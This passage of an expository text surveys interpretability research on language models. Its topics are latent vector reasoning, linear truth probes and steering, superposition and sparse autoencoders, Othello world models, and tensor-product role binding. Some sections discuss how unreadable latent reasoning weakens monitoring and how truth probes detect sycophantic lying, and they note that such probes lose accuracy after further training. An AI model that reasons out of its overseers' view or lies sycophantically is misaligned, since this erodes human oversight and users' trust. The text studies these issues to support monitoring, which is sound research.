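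A token can carry only a little information about such results. One choice out of 163,840 carries at most about 17 bits, whereas a vector of 7,168 16-bit numbers takes up 114,688 bits. The model keeps some of the rest, because it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens and can attend to them again. But a later layer's result can get back to the early layers only if the model writes it out as tokens. Writing it out also keeps small errors from building up from step to step, because the token is still exactly "340" even if the vector that led to it was slightly off.

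### Reasoning in vectors instead

Since 2025, several groups have tried to skip the tokens and let models reason in vectors, which researchers call latent reasoning. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) gives the general form:

h(t) = F(prompt, e(1), …, e(t))

e(t + 1) = g(h(t))

F is the transformer and h(t) is its final vector at the last position. The function g either leaves this vector unchanged or applies a learned conversion. The result, e(t + 1), becomes the next input in place of a token's embedding. After a set number of these steps, the model goes back to producing tokens.

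A model has to learn to use these inputs. A method called Coconut starts with written reasoning and replaces more of it with vectors at each stage of training. Another, CODI, trains a model so that its vectors lead to the same internal states as its own written reasoning.

A vector can keep several possibilities open, whereas sampling a token commits the model to one. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of this work, describes evidence that Coconut's vectors represent several lines of reasoning at once. This would allow something like a breadth-first search, which checks all the options one step away before going further. 虎嗅网's *AI真能学会心算？* (2026) also reports a proof by researchers at Berkeley and Princeton that transformers can learn to do internally the reasoning steps they would otherwise write out, from a number of examples that grows only polynomially.

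Feeding vectors back also causes problems. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) notes that the first layer has learned to process embeddings, but the final vectors lie in a different part of the space. One remedy is a "soft" embedding, the average of all token embeddings weighted by their probabilities. After "river bank", it would be 0.74 times the embedding of "flooded", plus 0.06 times that of "lent", plus 0.20 times that of "is". *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs* (2026) treats written reasoning as a path through the space of embeddings and explores points close to that path. It cautions that points elsewhere may not be useful inputs.

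The extra vectors may also do less reasoning than they appear to. According to earlier findings cited in *MUX* (2026), models often learn shortcuts when their training doesn't tie each vector to particular written steps. Training that does so reduces the shortcuts, but makes it harder for a vector to keep several hypotheses open, which was a main reason for using vectors. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) argues that models can achieve similar efficiency gains without the extra vectors, by using discrete tokens that don't have to spell out the reasoning in ordinary language.

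The question became practical in September 2026. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch article about a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth". In such designs, the vectors pass through the same layers several times before the model produces a token, so the model can do more computation without producing more text. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*, contrasts this with models that write their ideas in English, which are easier to interpret. Hashim quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Developers can monitor written reasoning by reading it, but to monitor reasoning in vectors they need tools that can extract information from activations.

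## Separating true from false statements in a model's activations

Linear probes like those Sanghavi used to read depth from a vision transformer can also test whether a language model's activations indicate that a statement is true. Such a probe compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, so it works only if a hyperplane separates the activations for true statements from those for false ones.

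McCarthy's Advice Taker would have treated a statement as true if it was a premise or followed from the premises. A language model has no list of premises. It computes vectors for a statement such as "The city of Paris is in France", but its design doesn't require those vectors to indicate whether the statement is true.

### A probe made from two averages

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Two true statements have the activations (3, 1) and (4, 2), and two false ones have (1, 1) and (0, 2). The true points average (3.5, 1.5) and the false ones (0.5, 1.5). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (3, 0). The probe scores a statement by the dot product of its activation with this direction. The threshold is the score of the point halfway between the averages, (2, 1.5), which is 3 × 2 + 0 × 1.5 = 6.

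| Statement | Activation | Score | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | (3, 1) | 9 | true |
| true | (4, 2) | 12 | true |
| false | (1, 1) | 3 | false |
| false | (0, 2) | 0 | false |
| new | (2.5, 4) | 7.5 | true |

The new statement's second number is larger than any in the training examples, but it does not affect the score because the direction has a 0 in that position. The score varies by degree, and only the threshold turns it into "true" or "false". Because the threshold is part of the probe, a successful probe does not show that the network itself divides statements this way.

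### Clusters of true and false statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used probes of this kind on Meta's LLaMA-2 models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They wanted to know whether the models represent truth in the same way across topics, so they collected simple statements in separate datasets:

| Dataset | Example | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Baghdad is in China. | false |
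| Negated cities | The city of Baghdad is not in China. | true |
| Translations | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". | false |
| Negated translations | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". | true |
| Larger | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | false |
| Smaller | Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four. | true |

Other datasets joined two city statements with "and" or "or". For "and", Marks and Tegmark made each city statement true with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71), so that the combined statement was true half the time.

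To find out which activations to examine, Marks and Tegmark gave the 13-billion-parameter model a prompt with two labelled examples, the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, and the words "This statement is:". They ran the prompt again with Toronto in place of Chicago. Then they copied one activation at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how far the output moved from FALSE towards TRUE. Copying had a large effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement and at the end of the prompt. The activations at the city's name probably encode the city, and those at the end of the prompt encode the answer. They therefore looked for a representation of truth in the activations at the end of the statement, mostly at the full stop.

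They plotted these activations in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points vary most. In the two larger models, the true and false statements of each simple dataset formed clearly separate clusters. The method does not use the true/false labels, so truth must be one of the main differences between these activations. Truth stands out partly because the statements within a dataset differ in little else.

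The direction from false to true was not always the same. In the smallest model, comparisons of numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction for "larger" statements was opposite to the direction for "smaller" statements, but in the 70-billion-parameter model the two were the same. The directions for city statements and their negations changed similarly across the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model. They were opposite in early layers, at right angles in later ones, and finally the same.

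Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers may compute how closely two things are associated. Paris and France are closely associated both in the true statement "Paris is in France" and in the false statement "Paris is not in France". Only later layers would compute something closer to truth.

### From numbers to Spanish words

A probe can succeed on one dataset by using a feature that only happens to correlate with truth in that dataset, so Marks and Tegmark tested their probes on other topics. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, later trained classifiers only on the statements' wording, using short sequences of letters and words, to see how much of the probes' success these classifiers could match.

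| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, 13 billion | Probe, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger and smaller | Translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Cities | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| Larger | Smaller | 0% | 7% | 55% |

Wording alone was enough to classify statements in the "larger" dataset with 99% accuracy. The numbers range from fifty-one to ninety-nine, so a statement that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true. Success on this dataset alone is therefore very weak evidence that a probe detects truth. The same cue gives 0% accuracy on "smaller", where the relationship is reversed, and it doesn't help with Spanish words. Wording therefore cannot explain why a probe trained on numbers classifies 97% of translations correctly.

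The results also depend on whether the training data include negated statements. A probe trained only on plain statements about cities often fails on negated ones, perhaps because it picks up on association between the terms. When the training data include both, association no longer predicts truth, so the probe has to rely on something else.

Probes might also be detecting whether text is probable rather than whether it is true. For translations, truth correlates at 0.95 with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model gives a statement, but for negated translations the correlation is −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the most probable country is France, which makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to distinguish probable from improbable text, and these did worse than chance on some of the datasets where truth and probability diverge. The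 probes trained on true and false statements must therefore detect something other than probability, though it could still be something close to truth, such as whether people commonly believe the statement.

### Changing the model's answer

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. To test for use, Marks and Tegmark added the truth direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. In the two-number example, adding (3, 0) to the false point (1, 1) gives (4, 1), which scores 12. They then measured D, the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE in the model's output. The effect on false statements is

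(D after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

Suppose D is normally −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones. If adding the direction raises D for false statements to 0.59, the effect is 1.19 / 1.4 = 0.85. An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. All the statements in this test were translations:

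| Direction from | Method | 13 billion: false to true | 13 billion: true to false | 70 billion: false to true | 70 billion: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negated cities | difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negated cities | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Larger and smaller | difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Probable and improbable text | difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

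A direction learned from statements about cities thus changes the model's answers about Spanish words. But the direction for probable text also had a large effect, although its probe was poor at recognising truth. Marks and Tegmark think the close link between truth and probability in the translations may explain this, but they could not settle the question. A strong effect on the output therefore does not by itself show that a direction encodes truth.

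Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, adjusts the probe's weights step by step to make the correct labels more probable. Its probes classified the translations about as well as the difference of means did, but their directions mostly had less effect on the model's answers. This can happen when another feature's direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction. Suppose truth adds (2, 0) to an activation, and an unrelated feature adds either (1, 1) or (−1, −1). False statements then lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and true ones at (3, 1) and (1, −1).

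The difference of means is (2, 0), which is exactly how a point changes when its statement goes from false to true. But this direction gives the false point (1, 1) and the true point (1, −1) the same score. The direction (1, −1) classifies better because it gives both true points a score of 2 and both false points a score of 0. However, adding it to the false point (1, 1) produces (2, 0), which removes the unrelated feature as well as making the statement true. The best direction for reading a concept can therefore differ from the best one for changing it.

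### Later tests of truth probes

Training a model only to predict text can lead it to distinguish true statements from false ones. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements appeared with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. The network first memorised individual facts. Much later, it learned to separate true from false statements linearly, which improved its predictions.

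Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the probing on four newer models from the Llama and Gemma families. They measured each probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a probe that gets every pair the wrong way round. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes for city statements were nearly perfect from layer 4 onward, but in layers 4 to 10 the same probes had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements. In the middle layers, they worked on both kinds of statement.

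The probes did worse on harder statements. One dataset contained claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these claims scored 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57. In arithmetic, a probe could identify correct sums with one operation, but one trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. In a logic program, the same rules determine the truth of a compound statement from its parts, however many parts there are. The probes did not detect an equally general truth value in the activations, but they examined only the last token and could have missed information stored elsewhere or in a non-linear form.

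The truth directions also depend on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues first asked the model whether a statement was correct, the directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without the question. But the question helped probes trained on one-operation sums, which then classified simple facts almost perfectly.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give a formula that helps explain these successes and failures. Suppose a probe built from two averages on one topic moves to another. If its scores there follow a bell curve, and the threshold is halfway between the new averages, its error rate is about

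Φ(−d × α / 2σ)

Here α is the cosine between the two topics' directions, d is the distance between the true and false averages in the new topic, and σ is the spread of the scores. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With d = 4σ, the error rates are:

| Cosine between directions | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −1 | 98% |

The last row corresponds to the early layers, where negation reverses the direction.

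Researchers disagree about what a failure to transfer means. Azizian and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that the probes learned nearly perpendicular directions for different tasks. Training on a mixture of tasks did not solve the problem, and the researchers concluded that there is no universal geometry of truth.

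Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, reached a different conclusion with Llama-3.3-70B. Their probes transferred well among definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. They failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lying, in which the model answers a science question and then switches after a user who claims expertise prefers another answer. But a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so a general direction existed even though training on a single kind of truth had not found it. Ying and colleagues propose that general and specialised truth directions coexist.

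In their steering experiments, adding one of the specialised directions raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while adding the general direction slightly lowered performance. The general direction may therefore contain information that the model doesn't use to produce its answers.

### Four claims about directions

The idea of a truth direction is one case of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Elhage and colleagues popularised the term in 2022, and more than 600 papers had used it by December 2025. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that count and distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses has such a direction, from a weak form, in which some do. A single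 counterexample refutes the strong form, but the weak form is very hard to refute. Finding a direction for one concept in one model does not guarantee finding one for another concept or in another model.

Kiho Park and colleagues divided the linear representation hypothesis into claims about the differences between representations, reading concepts from them, and changing those concepts. Other work adds a claim about how networks combine concepts.

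| Claim | Statement for an activation h |
|---|---|
| Differences | h(queen) − h(king) points the same way as h(woman) − h(man) |
| Reading | a weighted sum w · h shows whether the concept is present |
| Changing | replacing h with h + αv changes the concept in the output |
| Composing | h = b + x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + …, with one direction v for each concept |

In the formula for composing, b is a constant vector, and x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of the concepts.

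Park and colleagues' definition of changing is strict. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates it, adding a concept's vector must leave the probability of every unrelated concept z unchanged:

Pr(z | h + αv) = Pr(z | h)

Moving from "king" towards "queen", for instance, should not make the next word more likely to be French.

Directions are often less independent than this. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, measured 32 directions such as ugly to beautiful and hard to soft. When they moved a word such as "piano" towards "beautiful", the model also became more likely to describe it as soft. These side effects were larger when the cosine between the two directions was larger. But a survey of 1,750 Americans showed that people make similar associations, so beautiful and soft may not count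 as unrelated concepts.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that reading and changing activations involve different mathematical objects, even if both are lists of numbers. Suppose an otherwise identical network doubles the first number of every activation and halves the corresponding weights in its next layer. The two networks give identical outputs. In the two-number example, the change from false to true doubles from (3, 0) to (6, 0), but a probe's weights must halve from (3, 0) to (1.5, 0) to give the same scores. The new statement, now at (5, 4), still scores 7.5.

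Park and colleagues showed that a suitable way of measuring angles can unite the two kinds of direction. But as Lee and colleagues point out, the proof covers only the last layer. Most experiments on truth use earlier layers.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A space of a few thousand dimensions has only a few thousand mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model may need to represent far more concepts than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, the model represents concepts with directions that are only roughly perpendicular, so they interfere with each other somewhat.

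For example, a plane has room for three concepts at 120 degrees to one another: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product with each direction gives these readings:

| Active concepts | Activation | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

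If only one of A and B is active, a layer that sets negative readings to zero recovers it exactly. If both are active, the layer recovers each at half strength. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are active at a time. It also works better in thousands of dimensions, where many directions can be almost perpendicular.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions without labels. It is a small network that expands each activation h into a much longer list f and then rebuilds the activation from it:

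f = max(0, W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Training makes ĥ as close as possible to h while penalising large values in f, so only a few entries are active for any input. Each entry of f has its own direction, a column of W₂, and researchers interpret an entry by looking at the inputs that activate it. One entry in Pythia-70M responded to words beginning with "w". One in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing it made the model write about the bridge.

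Finding such entries does not prove the hypothesis, because the autoencoder can only describe an activation as a sum of directions. It would produce directions even for a concept that the model represents in another way. Lee and colleagues note that much research assumes the hypothesis to justify such tools.

### Black or white, mine or yours

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own. The network learned to predict legal next moves from lists of moves, such as "A4", without being given the rules or a picture of the board. Li and colleagues could recover the board from its activations using small neural networks as probes, but linear probes did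 poorly, so the network seemed to represent the board non-linearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used linear probes on the same network to classify each square as mine, yours or empty, rather than black, white or empty. "Mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is.

| Probe | Best accuracy in any layer |
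|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear: black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

The network predicts legal moves, which depend on whether each disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), not on its colour. A black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so the direction for black reverses after every move. Whether a disc is black is the exclusive-or of whether it is "mine" and whether it is White's turn, so a linear probe for colour fails.

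Nanda and colleagues also changed the network's internal representation of the board by adding a direction such as "mine" for one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors per position without the change and 0.10 with it. The network therefore uses this representation but may not depend on it alone, because late in the game it often computed the correct moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes first recovered the whole board.

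Garg tested how much of the board one can work out without computing any flips. A classifier given who had placed each disc, but not which discs had flipped, got 80% of squares right. The linear probe for black and white got only 75%, which is no evidence that the network tracks flips. When the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead, the same kind of classifier got 81% and Garg's linear probe got 99%. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found that seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, also learned the layout of the board from sequences of moves.

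### Weekdays on a circle

Some concepts do not fit on any single direction. Engels and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle. If Monday is day 0, the ideal position of day k is

(cos(360° × k/7), sin(360° × k/7))

Going two days forward is then a rotation of about 103 degrees, which takes Saturday to Monday. Engels and colleagues showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to calculate with days and months.

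This counts against the strong form of the hypothesis, because one direction cannot represent a cycle. Sunday and Monday would have to be at opposite ends, although they are neighbours. A linear probe can still pick out each day, since a straight line can separate any one of seven points on a circle from the other six. Yao and colleagues add that a circle fits a broader form of the hypothesis, in which a concept can occupy a plane instead of a line. Lee and colleagues list other shapes, such as spirals for numbers.

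On a circle of weekdays, points between Monday and Tuesday can represent times such as Monday night, and Engels and colleagues reported that models represent time continuously in this way. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B by moving an activation around the circle in equal steps at layer 2 and measuring the effect on later layers and on the output. The effect barely changed near each day but changed rapidly between days, and this contrast grew stronger from layer to layer.

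Gupta and colleagues also gave the model sentences with a day and a clock time. The activations for neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, but the time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as the time did. When they pushed the activation halfway to the next day, the model's predicted hour hardly changed.

The network therefore treats the days much like seven discrete states, even though its activations could take values in between, possibly because the model has a separate output token for each day. Gupta and colleagues excluded those tokens from the measurement, which weakened the steps but did not remove them.

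### How training moves directions

Further training can change a direction without removing the information. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a version trained further by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In both, a linear probe separated reasoning tasks from factual questions with an AUROC of 1.00, but the old and new directions were about 63 degrees apart (cosine 0.45). The experiment used 400 examples, and a classifier that saw only the words reached an AUROC of 0.99, so the result is better evidence that training can change a direction than that the model distinguishes reasoning from recall.

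Ying and colleagues found a related change when a base model is trained to be a chatbot. Probes trained on simple true and false statements detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama-70B, but only 0.62 in the chat version. A developer who monitors a model with a truth probe would therefore have to retest the probe, and perhaps retrain it, after each round of training the model.

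Such a developer also needs test data in which the wording does not reveal the answer. Garg re-examined probes that predicted a user's age, gender, education and social class from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with 94% to 98% accuracy. Classifiers given only the text of the conversations did about as well, at 92% to 98%. Language models had written the users' messages and made these attributes obvious in them. Llama-2-Chat may still represent its users, but the probes' accuracy does not establish that it does.

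## Evidence for symbol structures inside language-model vectors

A direction for truth or a circle of weekdays represents one property at a time, but a sentence's meaning also depends on how its words are arranged. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three words, and a formula such as chase(cats,dogs) distinguishes them by the order of its symbols. If a network only added the word vectors together, both sentences would have the same total.

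### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used structure of this kind to argue against neural networks as theories of the mind. An English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had only memorised phrases from a phrase book might be able to say one but not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn called the ordinary speaker's ability systematic and argued that thought is systematic too. They thought this was probably true of most animals as well, since it would be odd if an animal could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle but could never learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square.

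Their explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different positions. A program that can store loves(John,girl) has everything it needs to store loves(girl,John). A network whose states have no such parts might happen to represent both, but its design would not explain why the two abilities always go together.

A network could instead have a separate feature for each combination of a person and a role, such as "John-agent" and "John-patient". Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that if these features are atomic, they have no more in common with each other than either has with "has a handle". The network's ability to represent one would then be no reason to expect that it can represent the other.

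McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* describes a dilemma for connectionists. If networks cannot explain systematicity, they fail as a theory of the mind, but if they explain it by building thoughts out of symbols, they only implement a symbol system rather than offering an alternative to one.

### Binding words to roles

Paul Smolensky, then at the University of Colorado, developed a way for vectors to record structure, partly in response to this argument. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) treats a structure as a set of fillers, such as words, each paired with a role, such as subject or object. The network binds a filler to its role with the tensor product, which multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. It then adds the results for all the pairs.

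Suppose cats is (1, 2) and dogs is (3, 1). Their sum is (4, 3) in either order. Now let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1), and leave out the verb, which would need a third role:

```
cats as subject     dogs as object     cats chase dogs
     1  0                0  3                1  3
     2  0         +      0  1         =      2  1

dogs as subject     cats as object     dogs chase cats
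     3  0                0  1                3  1
     1  0         +      0  2         =      1  2
```

The two sentences now have different matrices. Taking the dot product of each row of the first sentence's matrix with (1, 0) gives its subject, (1, 2), or cats. Using (0, 1) instead gives (3, 1), or dogs. This calculation is called unbinding.

With these role vectors, each position simply has its own column. Most earlier networks handled structure in this way. NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English, had a separate group of input units for each of seven letter positions. Smolensky's method also works when the roles overlap. If the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is still (0, 1), "cats chase dogs" becomes

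```
1  4
2  3
```

The second column now mixes both words, but the dot product of each row with (1, 0) still gives cats, and with (−1, 1) it gives dogs. Unbinding is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. If both roles had the same vector, we could recover only the sum (4, 3).

This also answers the objection about atomic features. The vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object" both contain the vector for "cats". A network that can bind a word to one role can bind it to any other.

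Smolensky did not want networks merely to implement symbolic programs, because he thought the result would be just as brittle. But he thought networks without the strengths of symbols would never get beyond simple tasks. The learning methods of 1990 seemed too weak for a network to discover, on its own, representations for language that had those strengths. If one ever did, he wrote, researchers would still have to explain how the representation worked.

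### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for tensor products in networks that nobody had designed to use them. Smolensky is one of the four authors. Their method, DISCOVER, approximates a network's vector h with the equation

h ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here f₁ and r₁ are the vectors of the first filler and its role, and ⊗ is the tensor product. W and b turn the resulting matrix into a vector of the right length. The researchers decide which fillers and roles each input contains. Training then finds the values of f, r, W and b that bring the equation's output as close as possible to the network's vectors. Finally, the researchers replace the network's vector with the equation's and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

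The first tests used small networks that reverse lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. When the equation defined each letter's role as its position counted from both ends, accuracy was at least 99.98% in all ten networks. When it gave all letters the same role, so that it recorded which letters were present but not their order, accuracy was very poor. The unordered equation worked well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order doesn't matter.

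The results do not seem to come from giving the equation enough adjustable numbers to fit anything. A scheme that defined a letter's role by its two neighbours had 729 roles, but did worse than counting positions from both ends, which had only 21. McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with four types of network and three tasks, and positions counted from both ends gave an average accuracy of at least 97.3% in every combination.

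### Sentences stored at the full stop

McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B. Like Marks and Tegmark in their work on truth, they used the activation at the full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from this one vector. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder always reconstructed the sentence correctly from the models' own vectors. It did the same with vectors from an equation that used the roles of subject, verb and object.

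The decoder reconstructed 71% of more complex sentences exactly from vectors in the middle layer of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b. It reconstructed 96% from the equation's approximations of those vectors, although it had never trained on the approximations. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model's vectors contain the role–filler structure in a noisy form, and that the equation supplies a clean version.

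The equation receives the correct words and positions as input, so it can restore details that are faint or missing in the model's vector. But the decoder had learned only from the model's vectors, so it could hardly have used the equation's structure unless those vectors contained something similar.

For these sentences, roles based on word order worked much better than roles based on grammar. The full stop seems to store mainly the sequence of words and not a syntax tree.

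### Six symbolic tasks in GPT-OSS

To find out whether a language model itself uses the role–filler structure, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS six tasks and let it produce the answers without a separate decoder:

| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | solve problems such as 7 + −6 × 3 |
| Syllogisms | choose the conclusion that follows from two premises |
| Code execution | give the output of a short Python program |
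| Passivization | turn an active sentence into a passive one |
| Tense | put a past-tense sentence into the present |
| Questions | turn a statement into a yes/no question |

At every layer, the researchers replaced the vectors of all the input tokens except those for wording shared by every problem. The most successful equation modeled each token's vector as containing that token and all the earlier ones. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "helped" would contain "The", "spy" and "helped". Each role combined a word's position with the position of the token whose vector contained it, such as "subject noun, as represented at the verb".

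With these replacements, the average accuracy on each task was at most 2.36 percentage points below GPT-OSS's own, and the gap was largest in arithmetic. GPT-OSS itself solved 76% of the syllogisms and at least 94% of the problems in every other task.

The researchers wrote a separate parsing procedure for each task to assign these roles. In the code task, for example, a letter's role could be "second letter in the list that is the value of x". The experiment shows that vectors built from this division of the input contain nearly everything GPT-OSS needs to produce its answers. It doesn't show that the model would have divided the input in exactly this way, because the division came from the researchers' procedures.

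### Moving an adjective by arithmetic

If the vectors really are sums of role–filler pairs, subtracting one pair and adding another should change just one part of the input. The input "The economists stopped the polite tourists" should become "The polite economists stopped the tourists" after this change:

h − W(polite ⊗ object adjective) + W(polite ⊗ subject adjective)

McCoy and colleagues made such changes in GPT-OSS, at every layer and token where the equation called for them. In one arithmetic problem, −2 + 3 × −4, they replaced the 3 with an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. These are some of the results:

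| Change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers | 97.8% |
| Call a different function in a program | 95% |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause | 95.8% |

The average over all 31 kinds of change was 90.3%, so some of the others did considerably worse. This is still better evidence than the replacement test, because each change should produce a particular new answer. Changes that followed word order but ignored the sentence's grammatical structure usually failed.

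Changing only a word's own vectors was often enough to replace that word. Moving a word required changing the vectors of other tokens as well, so GPT-OSS seems to spread information about structure across the sentence.

### Pairs that the equation has not seen

These results don't show whether the networks combine words with roles or store each combination as a separate unit, like "John-agent", because a flexible enough equation could fit either. McCoy and colleagues therefore fitted the equation again with certain pairs left out. In the letter experiments, for example, they left out C in third place. The equation could then predict the vector for that pair only if the network combined C and third place in the same way as it combined other letters and places.

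Even without such a rule, the equation could get some answers right by elimination. Suppose a list has six letters and three are in unfamiliar positions. The three familiar pairs fill their places, which leaves three letters for three gaps. Those letters can be arranged in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so a random guess is right one time in six. With n unfamiliar pairs, the chance is 1/n!.

The equations did much better than this for nearly all the small networks, for the full stops in all seven language models, and for five of GPT-OSS's six tasks. In the sixth, arithmetic, the model may store at least some combinations of number and position as units, though noise could also have hidden a more general rule.

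DISCOVER is also limited because people choose the role schemes and the tasks use short inputs with a few fixed patterns. In earlier work on small networks, Soulos and colleagues found the roles automatically, but nobody has yet done this for the varied text that a chatbot handles. DISCOVER does not identify a unique way of binding either, because several other binding methods are special cases of the same equation.

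Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues, in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (2024), describe one way to combine two vectors, which is to multiply them position by position. The result has the same length as the original vectors. Suppose the vector for Washington is (1, −1, 1, −1) and the vector for Virginia is (1, 1, −1, −1). Their product, (1, −1, −1, 1), can represent the fact that George Washington was born in Virginia. Dividing it by the vector for Washington gives back the vector for Virginia. A network can add the vectors for several such facts together, but each answer then contains some noise from the other facts.

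### What probes and analogies have in common

Unbinding and linear probes both compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a matrix. Zhang and McCoy (2026) used this connection in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* to build probes directly from a fitted equation. Their probes for subjects, verbs and objects were about as accurate as ones trained in the usual way. The subject and object probes used the same word vectors and differed only in which role they unbound.

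Word analogies have a similar explanation. In the example with cats and dogs, changing the subject from cats to dogs always adds (dogs − cats) ⊗ subject, whatever the object is:

```
 2  0
-1  0
```

Zhang and McCoy's equation implies that the difference between the vectors for "cats chase mice" and "dogs chase mice" equals the difference between those for "cats chase birds" and "dogs chase birds". They found that offsets computed from the equation solved such sentence analogies at least as well as offsets between the models' own vectors. They kept the question's own sentences among the possible answers, which avoids the flaw Linzen found in the word2vec tests.

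The equation accounted for over 90% of the variation in the vectors of models designed to represent whole sentences. For ordinary language models, the paper reports only that it accounted for more than 60%. Some of the remaining variation may be irrelevant to the sentence, but the equation is clearly an incomplete description of these vectors.

### Categories as regions

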